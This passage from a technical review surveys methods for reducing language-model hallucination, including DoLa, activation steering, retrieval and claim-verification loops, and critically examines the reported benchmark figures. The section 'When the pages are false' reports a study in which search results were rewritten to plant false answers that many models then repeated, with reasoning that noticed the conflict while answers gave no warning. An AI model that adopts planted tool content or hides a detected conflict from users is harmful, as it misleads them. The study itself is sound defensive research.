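DoLa raised truthfulness in three of the four models, although Chuang and colleagues write that it did so consistently. In the fourth, LLaMA-33B, truthfulness fell by about 6 points, even though that model had the largest gain in answers that were both true and informative. Without DoLa, LLaMA-33B replied "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions, and the judge counts that reply as true. With DoLa, it mostly attempted an answer. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, it declined to comment without DoLa, but with DoLa it claimed that red shoes make it harder to hide.

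If the judge rated all of those replies as true, then 24.4 of LLaMA-33B's 61.9 other answers per 100 questions were true without DoLa, or 39%. With DoLa, 48.2 of 91.8 were true, or 53%. Despite this improvement, the model gave so many more of these answers that the number of false ones rose from 37.5 to 43.6 per 100 questions.

A different reference model had the opposite effect. When Chuang and colleagues contrasted LLaMA-33B with LLaMA-7B, 81.5% of the larger model's answers were true, but it declined to comment on 62.7% of the questions. The prompt mentioned "I have no comment" as a possible reply. The researchers suspect that the larger model followed this instruction better than the smaller one, and that the contrast amplified this difference as well as the difference in knowledge.

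The multiple-choice score MC2, which measures the total probability of the true options, rose by 13 to 23 points. MC1, which checks only whether the model ranks the best true option first, rose by 6.6 points for LLaMA-7B and changed by no more than 1.2 points for the larger models. The contrast seems to have shifted probability among the options more often than it changed the model's first choice.

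Some of the improved answers corrected popular myths. LLaMA-33B had answered that one must wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person, but with DoLa it correctly answered that one can do so immediately. Chuang and colleagues warn that DoLa cannot correct misinformation acquired in training, but a model trained on much of the web has probably processed both the myth and its correction, and DoLa can sometimes favour the correction. It could not do so if the training text contained only the myth.

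These models are all from early 2023. Without DoLa, none gave true and informative answers to much more than a third of the questions, so they had far more room to improve than current models. DoLa also did not help a small GPT-2 model. Chuang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method needs a model large enough to store different knowledge in different layers.

### Making the reference worse on purpose

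If a good reference model is one that makes the errors an operator wants to avoid, the operator can create one. In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2023) induced hallucinations in a model to make a factually weak version of it. During decoding, they amplified the original model's predictions and penalised those of the weak version. Guo et al. (2026) build on this approach in *DHI* and call the weak version an "evil LLM".

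Zhang and colleagues report that MC1 on TruthfulQA rose by 8 points for Llama2-7B-Chat and by 20 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which put them level with the ChatGPT and GPT-4 of the time. These are multiple-choice scores, so part of the gain might come from surface features of the options. For example, contrasting the model with a weak version that affirms every myth would raise the scores of denials, whether or not the model had learned the correct fact.

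Huang raises a further concern, which is that a deliberately weakened model may lose ordinary language ability along with its accuracy. Contrasting against it would then promote good grammar as well as truth. Some designs try to remove one ability at a time. DeCoRe, for example, disables only the attention heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, so the contrast favours tokens that depend on such information. (An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from other positions.)

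### Inference-Time Intervention

Activation steering changes the numbers inside the model before it computes any token probabilities. Inference-Time Intervention, the best-known version for truthfulness, adds a fixed vector to the output of selected attention heads. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, and Li and colleagues found that many of them carried almost no information about whether an answer was true. They therefore edited only the most informative ones:

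1. Run the model on questions paired with true and false answers, and record each head's output at the last token.
2. Fit a probe to each head and measure its accuracy on pairs held back from the fitting.
3. Choose the *K* heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues settled on 48.
4. For each chosen head, subtract its average output for false answers from its average output for true answers. This gives a direction, θ.
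5. While the model writes, add a multiple of θ to that head's output at every token.

The new output of a head is:

*x*′ = *x* + α × σ × θ

Here θ has length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α is the strength of the shift. With α = 15, one setting the researchers used, each chosen head's output moves 15 standard deviations along θ, far beyond its usual range.

Li and colleagues used the probes to choose which heads to edit and the difference between averages to set the direction of each edit. This raised the share of true and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3%, while using the probes' own weights as the direction raised it only to 34.8%. The best direction for detecting true answers was therefore not the best one for producing them. Adding random directions gave 31.2%, so the improvement doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

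For the main results in the table, the researchers found the directions on half of TruthfulQA and tested them on the other half. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B trained further to follow instructions. The last column gives the language-modelling loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Model | True | True and informative | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 45.1 | 30.5 → 42.3 | 2.16 → 2.41 |
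| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 2.56 → 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 2.63 → 3.36 |

The paper's abstract describes Alpaca's rise from 32.5% to 65.1% as a gain in truthfulness, but those figures count answers that are both true and informative. Alpaca's score for truth alone is close to this combined score. For Vicuna, the gap between the two scores grew from about 4 points to 15, so some of the gain in truth probably came from uninformative answers. Li and colleagues also found this trade-off on LLaMA-7B. As they increased the strength of the intervention, the model replied "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score eventually fell.

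The higher loss means the edited models predicted ordinary text less well. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the average probability (geometric mean) assigned to the actual next token fell by about 22% for LLaMA-7B and by about half for Vicuna. Editing less selectively could worsen prediction far more. When the researchers chose individual activations instead of whole heads, 55.3% of LLaMA-7B's answers were true, but the loss rose to 4.01 and only 39.2% of answers were both true and informative.

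In one comparison by Li and colleagues, putting worked examples in the prompt did better than steering. Each method used 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. With steering, 43.5% of LLaMA-7B's answers were true and informative, compared with 49.5% when those questions and their answers were in the prompt. Using both gave 51.4%, so steering added about 2 points to a good prompt. Steering leaves the prompt free for other uses, but worked examples are worth trying first.

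Both the directions and most of the test results came from TruthfulQA, where true answers are often denials, so the edit may partly push the model towards denying things. To check this, Li and colleagues applied the same edit, without adjustment, to other question sets. When the model had to rank the true answer above a plausible false one written by GPT-4, its accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. Most answers in these sets are things like names and dates, so a tendency to deny things would not help much. The edit therefore seems to capture something more general about truth, though its effect outside TruthfulQA was small.

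### Mean differences and projections

Steering doesn't require probes. In the simplest version, an operator picks a layer, records its activations for two contrasting sets of examples, and subtracts one average from the other:

*v* = average(*h* for true answers) − average(*h* for false answers)

*h*′ = *h* + α × *v*

Averaging over many pairs cancels much of the variation unrelated to truth, such as topic, but not differences that are consistent between the two sets. If the true answers are longer or more cautious, *v* will also push the model towards longer or more cautious answers. Huang suggests testing a vector on paraphrases that preserve the fact and on matched statements with the labels reversed.

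Adding *v* moves every activation by the same amount, even when the model was about to answer correctly. Spectral editing instead estimates projection operators from examples, as Huang describes it. It records activations for neutral, truthful and untruthful texts, and computes which directions vary together between the neutral texts and each of the other two. While the model writes, it keeps the components of the model's activations associated with the truthful texts and removes those associated with the untruthful ones.

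A projection's effect therefore depends on what the activation contains. Suppose the second number in a two-dimensional activation represents the unwanted component. Projecting it out turns (3, 4) into (3, 0) but leaves (3, 0) unchanged, whereas adding (0, −4) would turn the same two activations into (3, 0) and (3, −4). The advantage depends on the calibration texts, because the directions with the most variation may represent the texts' topics instead of their truth.

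Timing also affects what an edit does. An edit to the last position of the prompt directly affects the prediction of the first new token. It affects later tokens only if the model stores and reuses something computed from the edited activations. Inference-Time Intervention repeats its edit at every new token, so it can influence a long answer throughout but has more chances to disrupt the text.

### Which of these methods are training-free

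The table applies Huang's preparation scale, on which only T0 and T1 methods are strictly training-free.

| Method | What someone has to prepare | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding with a smaller model | Nothing, if a suitable small model exists | T0 |
| Context-aware decoding | Nothing, if the strength is fixed in advance | T0 |
| DoLa | A range of layers, chosen on validation questions | T1 |
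| Mean-difference steering | Averages over labelled examples | T1 |
| Spectral editing | Projections estimated from labelled examples | T1 |
| Induced hallucination | A misleading prompt, or a second model trained to hallucinate | T0 or T2 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | A fitted probe for every attention head | T2 |

Inference-Time Intervention is almost a T1 method, since the vectors it adds are plain averages. But it uses probes to select which heads to edit, and this improves the results. When Li and colleagues edited all the heads, 35.4% of LLaMA-7B's answers were true and informative, compared with 42.3% when they used the probes' selection.

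The method also makes it less clear whether the model counts as frozen. It adds the same vector at every step, so an operator can write that vector permanently into the model's bias terms, which are part of its weights. Li and colleagues released a version of Llama 2 edited in this way, which answers just as a steered model would, without extra software.

### Newer steering methods

Many papers on steering have since appeared. Huang's review includes 48 works that act mainly on internal states, 29 of them from 2026, though Huang notes that the review deliberately emphasises steering. Several recent methods try to limit the side effects of adding a fixed vector. ORBIT rotates activations by an amount that depends on the current input, and SKOP restricts edits that would change which earlier tokens the model attends to.

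In *Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) try to edit the model only when it seems about to make an error. They fit a probe at each layer and choose the layer where the probe best separates true from false answers, which was near the middle of all three models they tested. At that layer, they select the 50 activations that point most strongly towards a false answer. For each activation, they record a baseline, *b*, the level it stays below for 80% of true answers.

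While the model writes, the probe estimates the probability *c* that the current text is false. If *c* is above 0.45, the method reduces each selected activation that exceeds its baseline:

*h*′ = *h* − 0.9 × *c* × (*h* − *b*)

For example, if *h* is 5, the baseline is 3 and *c* is 0.8, the method removes 72% of the excess and the activation becomes 3.56. The method keeps the model's weights fixed but fits a probe, so it belongs at T2.

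The measured gains are small. LLaMA 3-8B ranked the true answer first on 33 of 100 TruthfulQA questions, up from 29. A simple version of DoLa gained 8 percentage points on the same model. The two smaller models, OPT-125M and Phi-3-mini, each did worse by one question. Yocam and colleagues set those results aside because the models started near chance, but Phi-3-mini started at 29%, the same as LLaMA.

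They also state that, of the methods they tested, only this one consistently improves "downstream accuracy". This measures how well a classifier sorted held-out answers into true and false, not how often the model answered correctly. On LLaMA, it rose from 81.33% to 82.00%, or one more correctly sorted answer out of 150.

The method avoided the higher loss that came with Inference-Time Intervention. The models predicted ordinary text as well as before, to four significant figures, and LLaMA's score on 100 general-knowledge questions did not change. This suggests that the edit rarely took effect on ordinary text, as one would want from a selective method. But it also did little to improve the answers LLaMA wrote itself, whose word overlap with the reference answers rose only from 0.216 to 0.218.

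## Supplying evidence before and during the answer

Unlike the methods described so far, retrieval can supply information that the weights lack, such as the fact that Chen has replaced Ortiz. A retrieval system searches an outside collection, such as the web or a company's files, for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model then computes P(answer | question, passage) instead of P(answer | question). Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

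This helps only if the search finds a passage with the answer, the passage is right, and the model uses it. Huang notes that a failure at any of these points can produce the same wrong answer.

### Searching once with the question

The simplest design searches before the model writes anything. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, introduced a version called FreshPrompt:

1. Send the user's question, word for word, to Google Search.
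2. Collect the web results along with extras such as Google's answer box and related questions that other people search for.
3. Put every result into the same format, with its source, date, title and a snippet of text.
4. Sort the results from oldest to newest and keep the last ten, so that the newest stands closest to the question.
5. Give the model five worked examples of reasoning over such results, then the results themselves, then the question.

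In April 2023 they tested it with GPT-4 on the original 500-question test set of FreshQA. Accuracy rose from 28.6% to 75.6% under strict scoring, where any false or outdated detail makes an answer wrong. It rose from 46.4% to 77.8% under relaxed scoring, where only the main answer has to be correct. The table gives the strict scores by type of question.

| Type of question | GPT-4 alone | With FreshPrompt |
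|---|---|---|
| Answer changes within a year or so | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| Answer changes over several years | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Answer almost never changes | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| False premise | 33.9% | 71.0% |

The search removed fewer falsehoods than these gains suggest. Without search, GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, and these refusals earned no credit even though they contained no false claims. On facts from before 2022, strict accuracy rose by 30.5 points but relaxed accuracy rose by only 9.9, so GPT-4 had often given the right main answer already.

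The number of results mattered most. GPT-4 scored 61.4% with one result and 77.6% with fifteen. The model also contributed a good deal, since Google's top answer was right only 39.6% of the time. Adding an instruction to check the question's premise raised GPT-4's score on false-premise questions from 71.0% to 77.4% and hardly changed its overall score, but it lowered GPT-3.5's overall score from 56.0% to 35.2%.

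### Drafting first and searching with the draft

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced REFEED in *Improving Language Models via Plug-and-Play Retrieval Feedback*. The model first drafts an answer. REFEED then searches Wikipedia with both the question and the draft, because the question may share few words with the passage that answers it. It gives the model the ten best passages and asks for a refined answer.

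Even a wrong draft answer can help a search find the right evidence. When asked when *Deadpool 2* came out, text-davinci-003 answered June 1, 2018. A search using only the question found a passage that gave the same date, which the studio had announced early on. Adding the wrong date to the query turned up a different passage, which explained that the release had been moved from June 1 to May 18. The model then corrected its answer.

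Yu and colleagues added two refinements. In the first, the model samples several candidate answers and the system searches with each, so the search doesn't depend on a single guess. The system then merges the passages, removes duplicates and keeps the ten that best match the queries. The final prompt contains these passages and all the candidates.

The second refinement lets the system keep the answer it had before retrieval. It computes the average token log-probability of the initial answer, given the prompt without passages, and of the refined answer, given the prompt with them, then returns the answer with the higher average. This guards against misleading passages, but the choice again depends on the model's confidence. If the model assigns a misconception high probability, the rule may restore an error that the search had corrected.

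The table shows how often text-davinci-003's response exactly matched an accepted answer when the prompt contained no worked examples. Of the three question sets, only HotpotQA requires combining several facts.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.9% | 65.8% | 26.0% |
| Search with the question | 31.7% | 61.4% | 35.2% |
| REFEED | 39.6% | 68.9% | 41.5% |

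With worked examples in the prompt, REFEED's gains over no search shrank to 3.6 points on Natural Questions and 0.6 on TriviaQA, though the gain on HotpotQA was still 10.3. Some of the larger gains without examples may therefore have come from putting answers in the expected form. REFEED's refinements added little. On Codex, another OpenAI model, using one candidate answer instead of several lowered scores on these three datasets by an average of 1.1 points, and removing the choice between answers lowered them by 0.8.

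### Searching between reasoning steps

To answer some questions, a system must find one fact before it can search for another. In ReAct, a model can call a search tool after any reasoning step, read the result and continue. Interleaved retrieval uses the model's latest reasoning as the next query, and Self-Ask has the model write out each sub-question. Huang describes all three as ways to let later queries depend on new information. Some other systems search only when the model's token probabilities are low.

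Suppose a user asks in which US state the singer of the theme song for season 5 of *The Wire* was born. Pages about the series probably don't give the singer's birthplace, so one search may not be enough. With search between steps, the process might run as follows:

1. The model writes that it needs the singer's name and searches for it.
2. A page on the series names Steve Earle.
3. The model searches for Earle's birthplace.
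4. A biography gives Virginia, and the model answers "Virginia".

Now suppose the first search also returns a page on the song that lists Tom Waits as its writer, and the model wrongly identifies him as the singer. It then searches for his birthplace, finds an accurate biography and answers "California". The biography supports the claim that Waits was born in California, so further searches about him would only add accurate facts about the wrong man. To find the error, the system has to return to the first step. This mistake is realistic, since text-davinci-003 named Waits as the singer in one of Yu and colleagues' examples.

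One broad search can work better than searching in steps. In Vu and colleagues' test on questions that need several steps, GPT-4 scored 66.7% with FreshPrompt, which searches once, and 55.6% with Self-Ask, which searches in steps, compared with 25.9% without search. With GPT-3.5 the two methods were nearly level, at 47.2% for FreshPrompt and 48.1% for Self-Ask. The systems received different evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching in steps.

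### Current models with and without search

The most direct recent comparison is *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025), a preprint whose current version reports tests from August 2026. Kale asked four commercial models 783 questions about older facts, with their makers' search tools off and then on. Another 288 questions covered facts that had changed since the models were trained, such as who holds a post. The models decided whether to search, up to twice per question. For the changed facts, Kale also tried always giving the model a summary of the top two Google results.

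| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, own search | Changed facts, own search | Changed facts, fixed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |

Search brought the smaller models much closer to the larger ones. GPT-5 led GPT-5-mini by 23.2 points when answering from memory but by only 6.1 with search. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern on the FACTS suite, where GPT-5 led by 39.8 points from memory and 9.8 with search, although the suite uses different questions for memory and for search.

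On the changed facts, the models did search on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions but still gave many wrong answers. The fixed procedure did far better with the same models. This favours the old design of always searching with the question, at least for simple questions, but the two arrangements also used different search engines. The choice of search tool can greatly affect accuracy. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test on recent news, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 16% higher with OpenAI's own search service than with the benchmark's, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 42% lower with Anthropic's. Instructions also affect when models search. The system prompt in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) told models to search only for current information or obscure facts, which gives little reason to look up a popular misconception.

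Kale also counted the answers that changed when a model searched for older facts. Haiku corrected 295 of 438 wrong answers (67%) and changed 33 of 243 right answers to wrong ones (14%). At those rates, search would raise accuracy for any model that starts below about 83%. Kale's counts for the other three models don't match their reported accuracy, so their exact gains need confirmation.

In other results, the benefit of search depends on whether the answer can be looked up. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on the rules for shipping dangerous goods. When questions asked for entries in the code's list of goods, search raised the average score of three small models by 25.0 points and GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 32.2% to 81.9%. In another section of the test, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 53.6% without search and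 53.2% with it.

The makers of these models have all since released stronger ones, and the tests mostly use short questions. However, OpenAI also found fewer errors in gpt-5-thinking's longer answers when it could search.

### When the search misses or the model overlooks the answer

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, used Google Search to collect ten passages for each of about 1,000 questions from four datasets. About 70% of the passages did not directly contain the right answer.

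Such passages can lower accuracy on questions that models often answer well from memory. Retrieval lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 82.0% to 76.7% on TriviaQA and from 47.1% to 44.4% on Natural Questions. It raised accuracy from 50.4% to 58.0% on biomedical questions and from 29.8% to 36.0% on PopQA, which covers less well-known subjects. In a separate test where every passage was unhelpful, Claude scored over 50 points lower with the passages than without any, so a search that finds nothing useful can make answers worse unless the system discards the passages.

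Models sometimes answer incorrectly even when the correct answer is in the prompt. For the *Wire* question, Yu and colleagues' baseline retrieved a passage that named Earle as the performer, but the model answered "Waits". In another example, text-davinci-003 correctly dated the third season of *Grace and Frankie* to March 24, 2017. REFEED then retrieved an accurate passage that listed the dates of three seasons in a row, and the model changed its answer to the date listed for the fourth season.

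Long prompts add to this problem. Huang reports that moving a relevant passage to another place in the prompt changes how well models answer. Order had a small effect in Vu and colleagues' test, but their prompt contained only ten short snippets. GPT-4 scored 74.8% with the snippets sorted by date and 72.4% with them in random order.

In Kale's study, two annotators sorted a sample of the wrong answers that models gave after searching by cause. Of Haiku's wrong answers about facts that had changed, they attributed 47.9% to outdated or poor sources, 39.4% to badly formulated queries and 12.7% to misuse of good evidence. For short questions like these, better queries and sources would probably help more than better use of the evidence found.

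### When the pages are false

A model that relies on retrieved pages can also repeat their errors. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models search the web for answers to 418 FreshQA questions and had another model rewrite the search results to contain a false answer. For example, the results for a question about the German chancellor named Olaf Scholz, the former chancellor.

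The models gave the planted answer 68.0% of the time when it was plausible. They did so on 56.4% of the questions they had answered correctly without search. They gave it 36.9% of the time when it was an invented name and 12.6% of the time when it was an unrelated value, such as "11" for the chancellor. Stronger models gave the planted answer less often, but on a subset of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still abandoned 33.3% to 40.0% of their right answers.

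Some of this deference is reasonable, because a model's memory of who holds an office may be out of date. A model that never deferred to newer pages would still name Ortiz after Chen had taken over. But that reason doesn't apply to facts that never change. All 14 models initially named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to a monkey called Albert II after reading the altered results. The test was severe, though, because the results for each question were rewritten to include one fixed false answer, whereas an ordinary search on a well-known fact would probably return some correct pages.

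Across the search and calculation tasks, the models included a warning in only 4.2% of final answers that contained a planted falsehood. In the search task, 62.8% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's available reasoning summaries for such answers mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user.

The answer "Scholz" was faithful to the altered pages but false. One model can also be better than another at finding the right answer but worse at keeping to a source. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% at finding facts by searching, compared with 63.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 69.0% at keeping to a supplied document, compared with 74.2%.

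Telling a model to be more sceptical of search results can make it less accurate when those results are correct. When Yang and colleagues instructed six models to compare search results with their prior knowledge, adoption of false answers fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct pages also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. If a share *x* of questions brings up false pages, and every false answer the model avoids becomes a right one, the instruction gains 7.8*x* points and loses 3.3(1 − *x*). It therefore improves overall accuracy only if *x* exceeds 3.3 ÷ 11.1, or about 30%. Ordinary searches probably return false pages less often than that. Instructing the models to verify conflicting results with more searches lowered adoption of false answers less, to 70.0%, but left accuracy with correct pages at 94.2%.

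### Choosing between memory and a document

When a model's memory and a document disagree, either can be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared Claude's answers with and without retrieval and found that exactly one of the two was right for 19.2% of the questions. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts, and the answer with retrieval was right in the other 52.6%. A system that always chose the correct one of the two answers would therefore score about 9 percentage points higher than one that always used retrieval (19.2 × 0.474).

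Whether a model tends to favor its memory or a document depends partly on how researchers construct the conflict between them. Some experiments replace only a name in a passage. Others use a coherent false account, and Huang reports that models are highly receptive to such an account when it is the only outside evidence.

Astute RAG, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, makes the disagreement explicit before the model answers:

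1. The model writes down what it remembers about the question as a short passage, or nothing if it has no reliable information.
2. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as the model's own memory or external retrieval.
3. The model groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant ones.
4. It proposes an answer for each group and picks the one it judges most reliable.

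In one example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own passage named Zachary Levi, while four retrieved passages named Jason Lee. The model assigned 95% confidence to Lee and 25% to Levi, and correctly answered "Jason Lee".

The method requires no training and works through a text interface. Across the four datasets, it raised Claude's accuracy to 61.7%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary retrieval and 54.5% for memory alone. It resolved about 80% of the conflicts correctly, which would account for roughly 5 of the 6.2 points gained over ordinary retrieval. When every passage was unhelpful, its accuracy was close to that of memory alone.

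The source labels seem to have contributed little. Adding them raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions, lowered it by 0.7 on TriviaQA and raised it by 0.6 overall. These figures match the paper's results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With about 1,000 questions across four datasets, the first two changes represent only a few questions each. In Yang and colleagues' test, the outlet named in the label also made almost no difference. Six models gave the planted answer 72.2% of the time when the label was Reuters and 72.0% when it was Reddit.

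A label shows where a passage came from but not whether it is right. Counting how many passages agree isn't a reliable check either because, as Huang points out, several retrieved passages may derive from one article. If that article is wrong, a system that groups passages by agreement may count the copies as independent support.

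## Checking and rewriting claims with search and tools

A model can write an answer that disagrees with the search results in its prompt, even when those results are good. A system can therefore check the draft and rewrite whatever the evidence contradicts. Chain-of-Verification takes this evidence from the model's memory, while the systems described here get it from a search engine, a database or a program.

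### The basic loop

Most of these systems follow some version of the same steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. The system splits the draft into claims, or writes a question about each.
3. It looks for evidence on each claim.
4. A judge, usually a language model, decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
5. The model rewrites the contradicted claims.
6. The loop stops when every claim passes, when the answer no longer changes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

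*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a draft made three claims about India's 7th Central Pay Commission: that Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur headed it, that it dated from 2014, and that it submitted its report in 2016. A search found a passage on all three.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur headed the commission | Names A. K. Mathur as chair | Supported | Keep |
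| The commission dated from 2014 | Gives February 2014 for its appointment | Supported | Keep |
| It submitted its report in 2016 | Gives November 19, 2015 | Contradicted | Change 2016 to 2015 |

On a second pass, all three claims would agree with the passage and the loop would stop. If the search had found nothing about the report's date, the system would have had to keep the third claim, delete it or mark it as unverified, and systems differ in which of these they do.

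### LLM-Augmenter

Microsoft's LLM-Augmenter checks a whole reply at once. Its working memory holds the user's question, the earlier conversation, the evidence, the candidate replies, a score for each reply and feedback on how to improve it. A policy uses this memory to choose whether to fetch evidence, call ChatGPT or send the reply next.

Fetching evidence can take three steps. A retriever collects passages and tables, a linker adds background on the names in them, and a chainer drops irrelevant material and connects the rest into chains of evidence. For example, to identify the player who joined the Los Angeles Galaxy football club in 2013 from a team with 12 international titles, the system needed one chain about the club's transfers and another about the players' former clubs.

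A utility function then scores the reply. In the conversation tests, it measured how many words the reply shared with the evidence. If the score was too low, the system added a stock message to the prompt, telling ChatGPT that its response was inconsistent with the evidence and asking for another. In Microsoft's example about a local Indian restaurant, the first reply failed this test and the second passed. Feedback can also be more specific, such as pointing out that the evidence doesn't mention how many titles a team has won.

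Developers can train the policy, the evidence consolidator and the utility function while the language model stays frozen. Microsoft used a hand-written policy for its main results with ChatGPT and trained a small network as the policy only in a separate experiment.

The table separates the effect of the evidence from the effect of the feedback. The first four rows show word overlap with the evidence that human writers used, and the last row shows overlap with the correct answer. "Ideal" evidence means the system received the human writers' evidence directly.

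| Test | ChatGPT alone | With evidence | With evidence and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, retrieved evidence | 26.7 | 35.0 | 36.4 |
| News, ideal evidence | 26.7 | 57.4 | 60.8 |
| Customer service, retrieved evidence | 31.3 | 34.1 | 37.4 |
| Customer service, ideal evidence | 31.3 | 45.6 | 52.8 |
| Wikipedia questions | 0.6 | 8.1 | 11.8 |

Feedback improved the results in every test, but on news the evidence helped far more. Drawing two replies and keeping the higher-scoring one worked much less well than feedback, so the benefit didn't come only from having a second attempt. However, the conversation tests used much the same measure to trigger revisions and to grade the results. Feedback also made customer-service replies based on retrieved evidence 38% longer. These gains show that ChatGPT used more of the evidence, but they don't directly show that it made fewer false claims.

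The human ratings need similar caution. The 32.3% gain in usefulness is a relative increase, from 34.07 to 45.07, and the raters hardly agreed (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The Wikipedia test is more direct, but its scores are very low, partly because the retrieved evidence contained the right answer only about half the time.

### CRITIC

In CRITIC (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model uses the tools while it writes the critique. It first reasons its way to an answer, then checks whether that answer is plausible and true, using Google searches that each return up to 400 characters from the top page. The model writes a new answer based on the critique and can repeat the process for up to three rounds, stopping early once the answer stops changing. The method needs no training because worked examples in the prompt show the model what to do.

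The researchers tested 500 questions from each of three datasets. The table gives ChatGPT's F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the accepted answers.

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 64.3 | 79.2 | 42.8 | – |
| Vote over ten answers | 65.4 | 81.3 | 47.0 | 2.5 |
| CRITIC without search | 67.3 | 79.9 | 46.1 | 2.3 |
| CRITIC with search | 74.9 | 81.7 | 52.9 | 7.7 |
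| CRITIC with search, wrong answers only | 79.9 | 86.6 | 56.9 | 12.4 |

Search therefore accounts for 5.4 of the 7.7 points. Without it, ChatGPT's critiques helped about as much as a simple vote. For the older text-davinci-003, critiques lowered the average by 0.03 points without search and raised it by 5.6 with search. Search helped least on TriviaQA, where voting did almost as well.

The last row isn't achievable in practice, because it uses the known answers to decide which responses to revise. It suggests that CRITIC lost almost 5 points by changing answers that were already right.

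For mathematics, the model wrote a Python program and received its error messages and result as feedback. ChatGPT's accuracy rose by an average of 7.0 points over three datasets, but it rose by 5.5 points even without this feedback. Gou and colleagues call external feedback crucial, but their results support that claim much better for factual questions than for these programs. A program's output can show that the code crashed, but it may not show that the code solved the wrong problem.

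### RARR

RARR is designed to change as little of the draft as possible. PaLM, a Google language model, writes questions that cover the whole passage, and the system runs a Google search for each. A ranking model picks the best four-sentence snippet. PaLM then writes the answers that the draft and the snippet imply and judges whether they agree. It edits the draft only if they disagree, after identifying the words to change. The system rejects very large edits and returns the revised text with up to five supporting snippets.

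The wording of a query can determine what the search finds. One draft claimed that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence found an article that repeated the claim, while searching for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

Gao and colleagues scored revisions in two ways. Attribution is the share of sentences that the snippets fully support, in the opinion of human raters. Preservation asks whether the revision keeps the draft's intent and how much of the text it leaves alone:

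share of text preserved = 1 − (number of character edits ÷ length of the original), with a minimum of 0

Correcting the year of the pay commission's report from 2016 to 2015 changes one character in 131, which gives a score of 0.99. Attribution alone would be easy to maximise, since an editor could replace any draft with a copy of a retrieved page.

The table gives the results for 150 of PaLM's answers to Natural Questions. EFEC, an editor trained on Wikipedia passages, received the same evidence as RARR.

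| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Gain in points | Intent preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 8.0 | 90.0% |
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 12.9 | 16.0% |

EFEC often improved attribution by deleting text. It reduced the pay-commission passage to one sentence giving the year the commission was created, which was accurate but left out the chair and the report. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EFEC, because it was trained on single sentences.

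RARR still left 56.6% of sentences without full support. It tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for. Some of these are false, and others are too obvious for anyone to have written down, such as the claim that video games require electricity.

Gao and colleagues also stress that attributing a claim to a source doesn't make it true, so they had PaLM extract a short answer from each revised passage and compared it with the known answer. RARR improved accuracy on Natural Questions by roughly 5%. On yes/no questions that need several reasoning steps, every editor they tested lowered accuracy, by up to 2.6%.

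### Checking long research reports

Some of RARR's successors, including the system in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), also work on drafts. But much recent work concerns "deep research" agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. One report can contain hundreds of claims.

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results on the second kind of failure from DRBench, a 2025 set of 100 PhD-level research tasks. The cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, though newer agents may do better.

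Some of these errors arise when one agent passes its findings to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined each agent's work separately and distinguished four kinds of mistake: claims that no source supports, reliance on uncited claims from an earlier agent, output without citations, and citations that support only part of a claim. Most agents made many mistakes, except those that summarised a single document.

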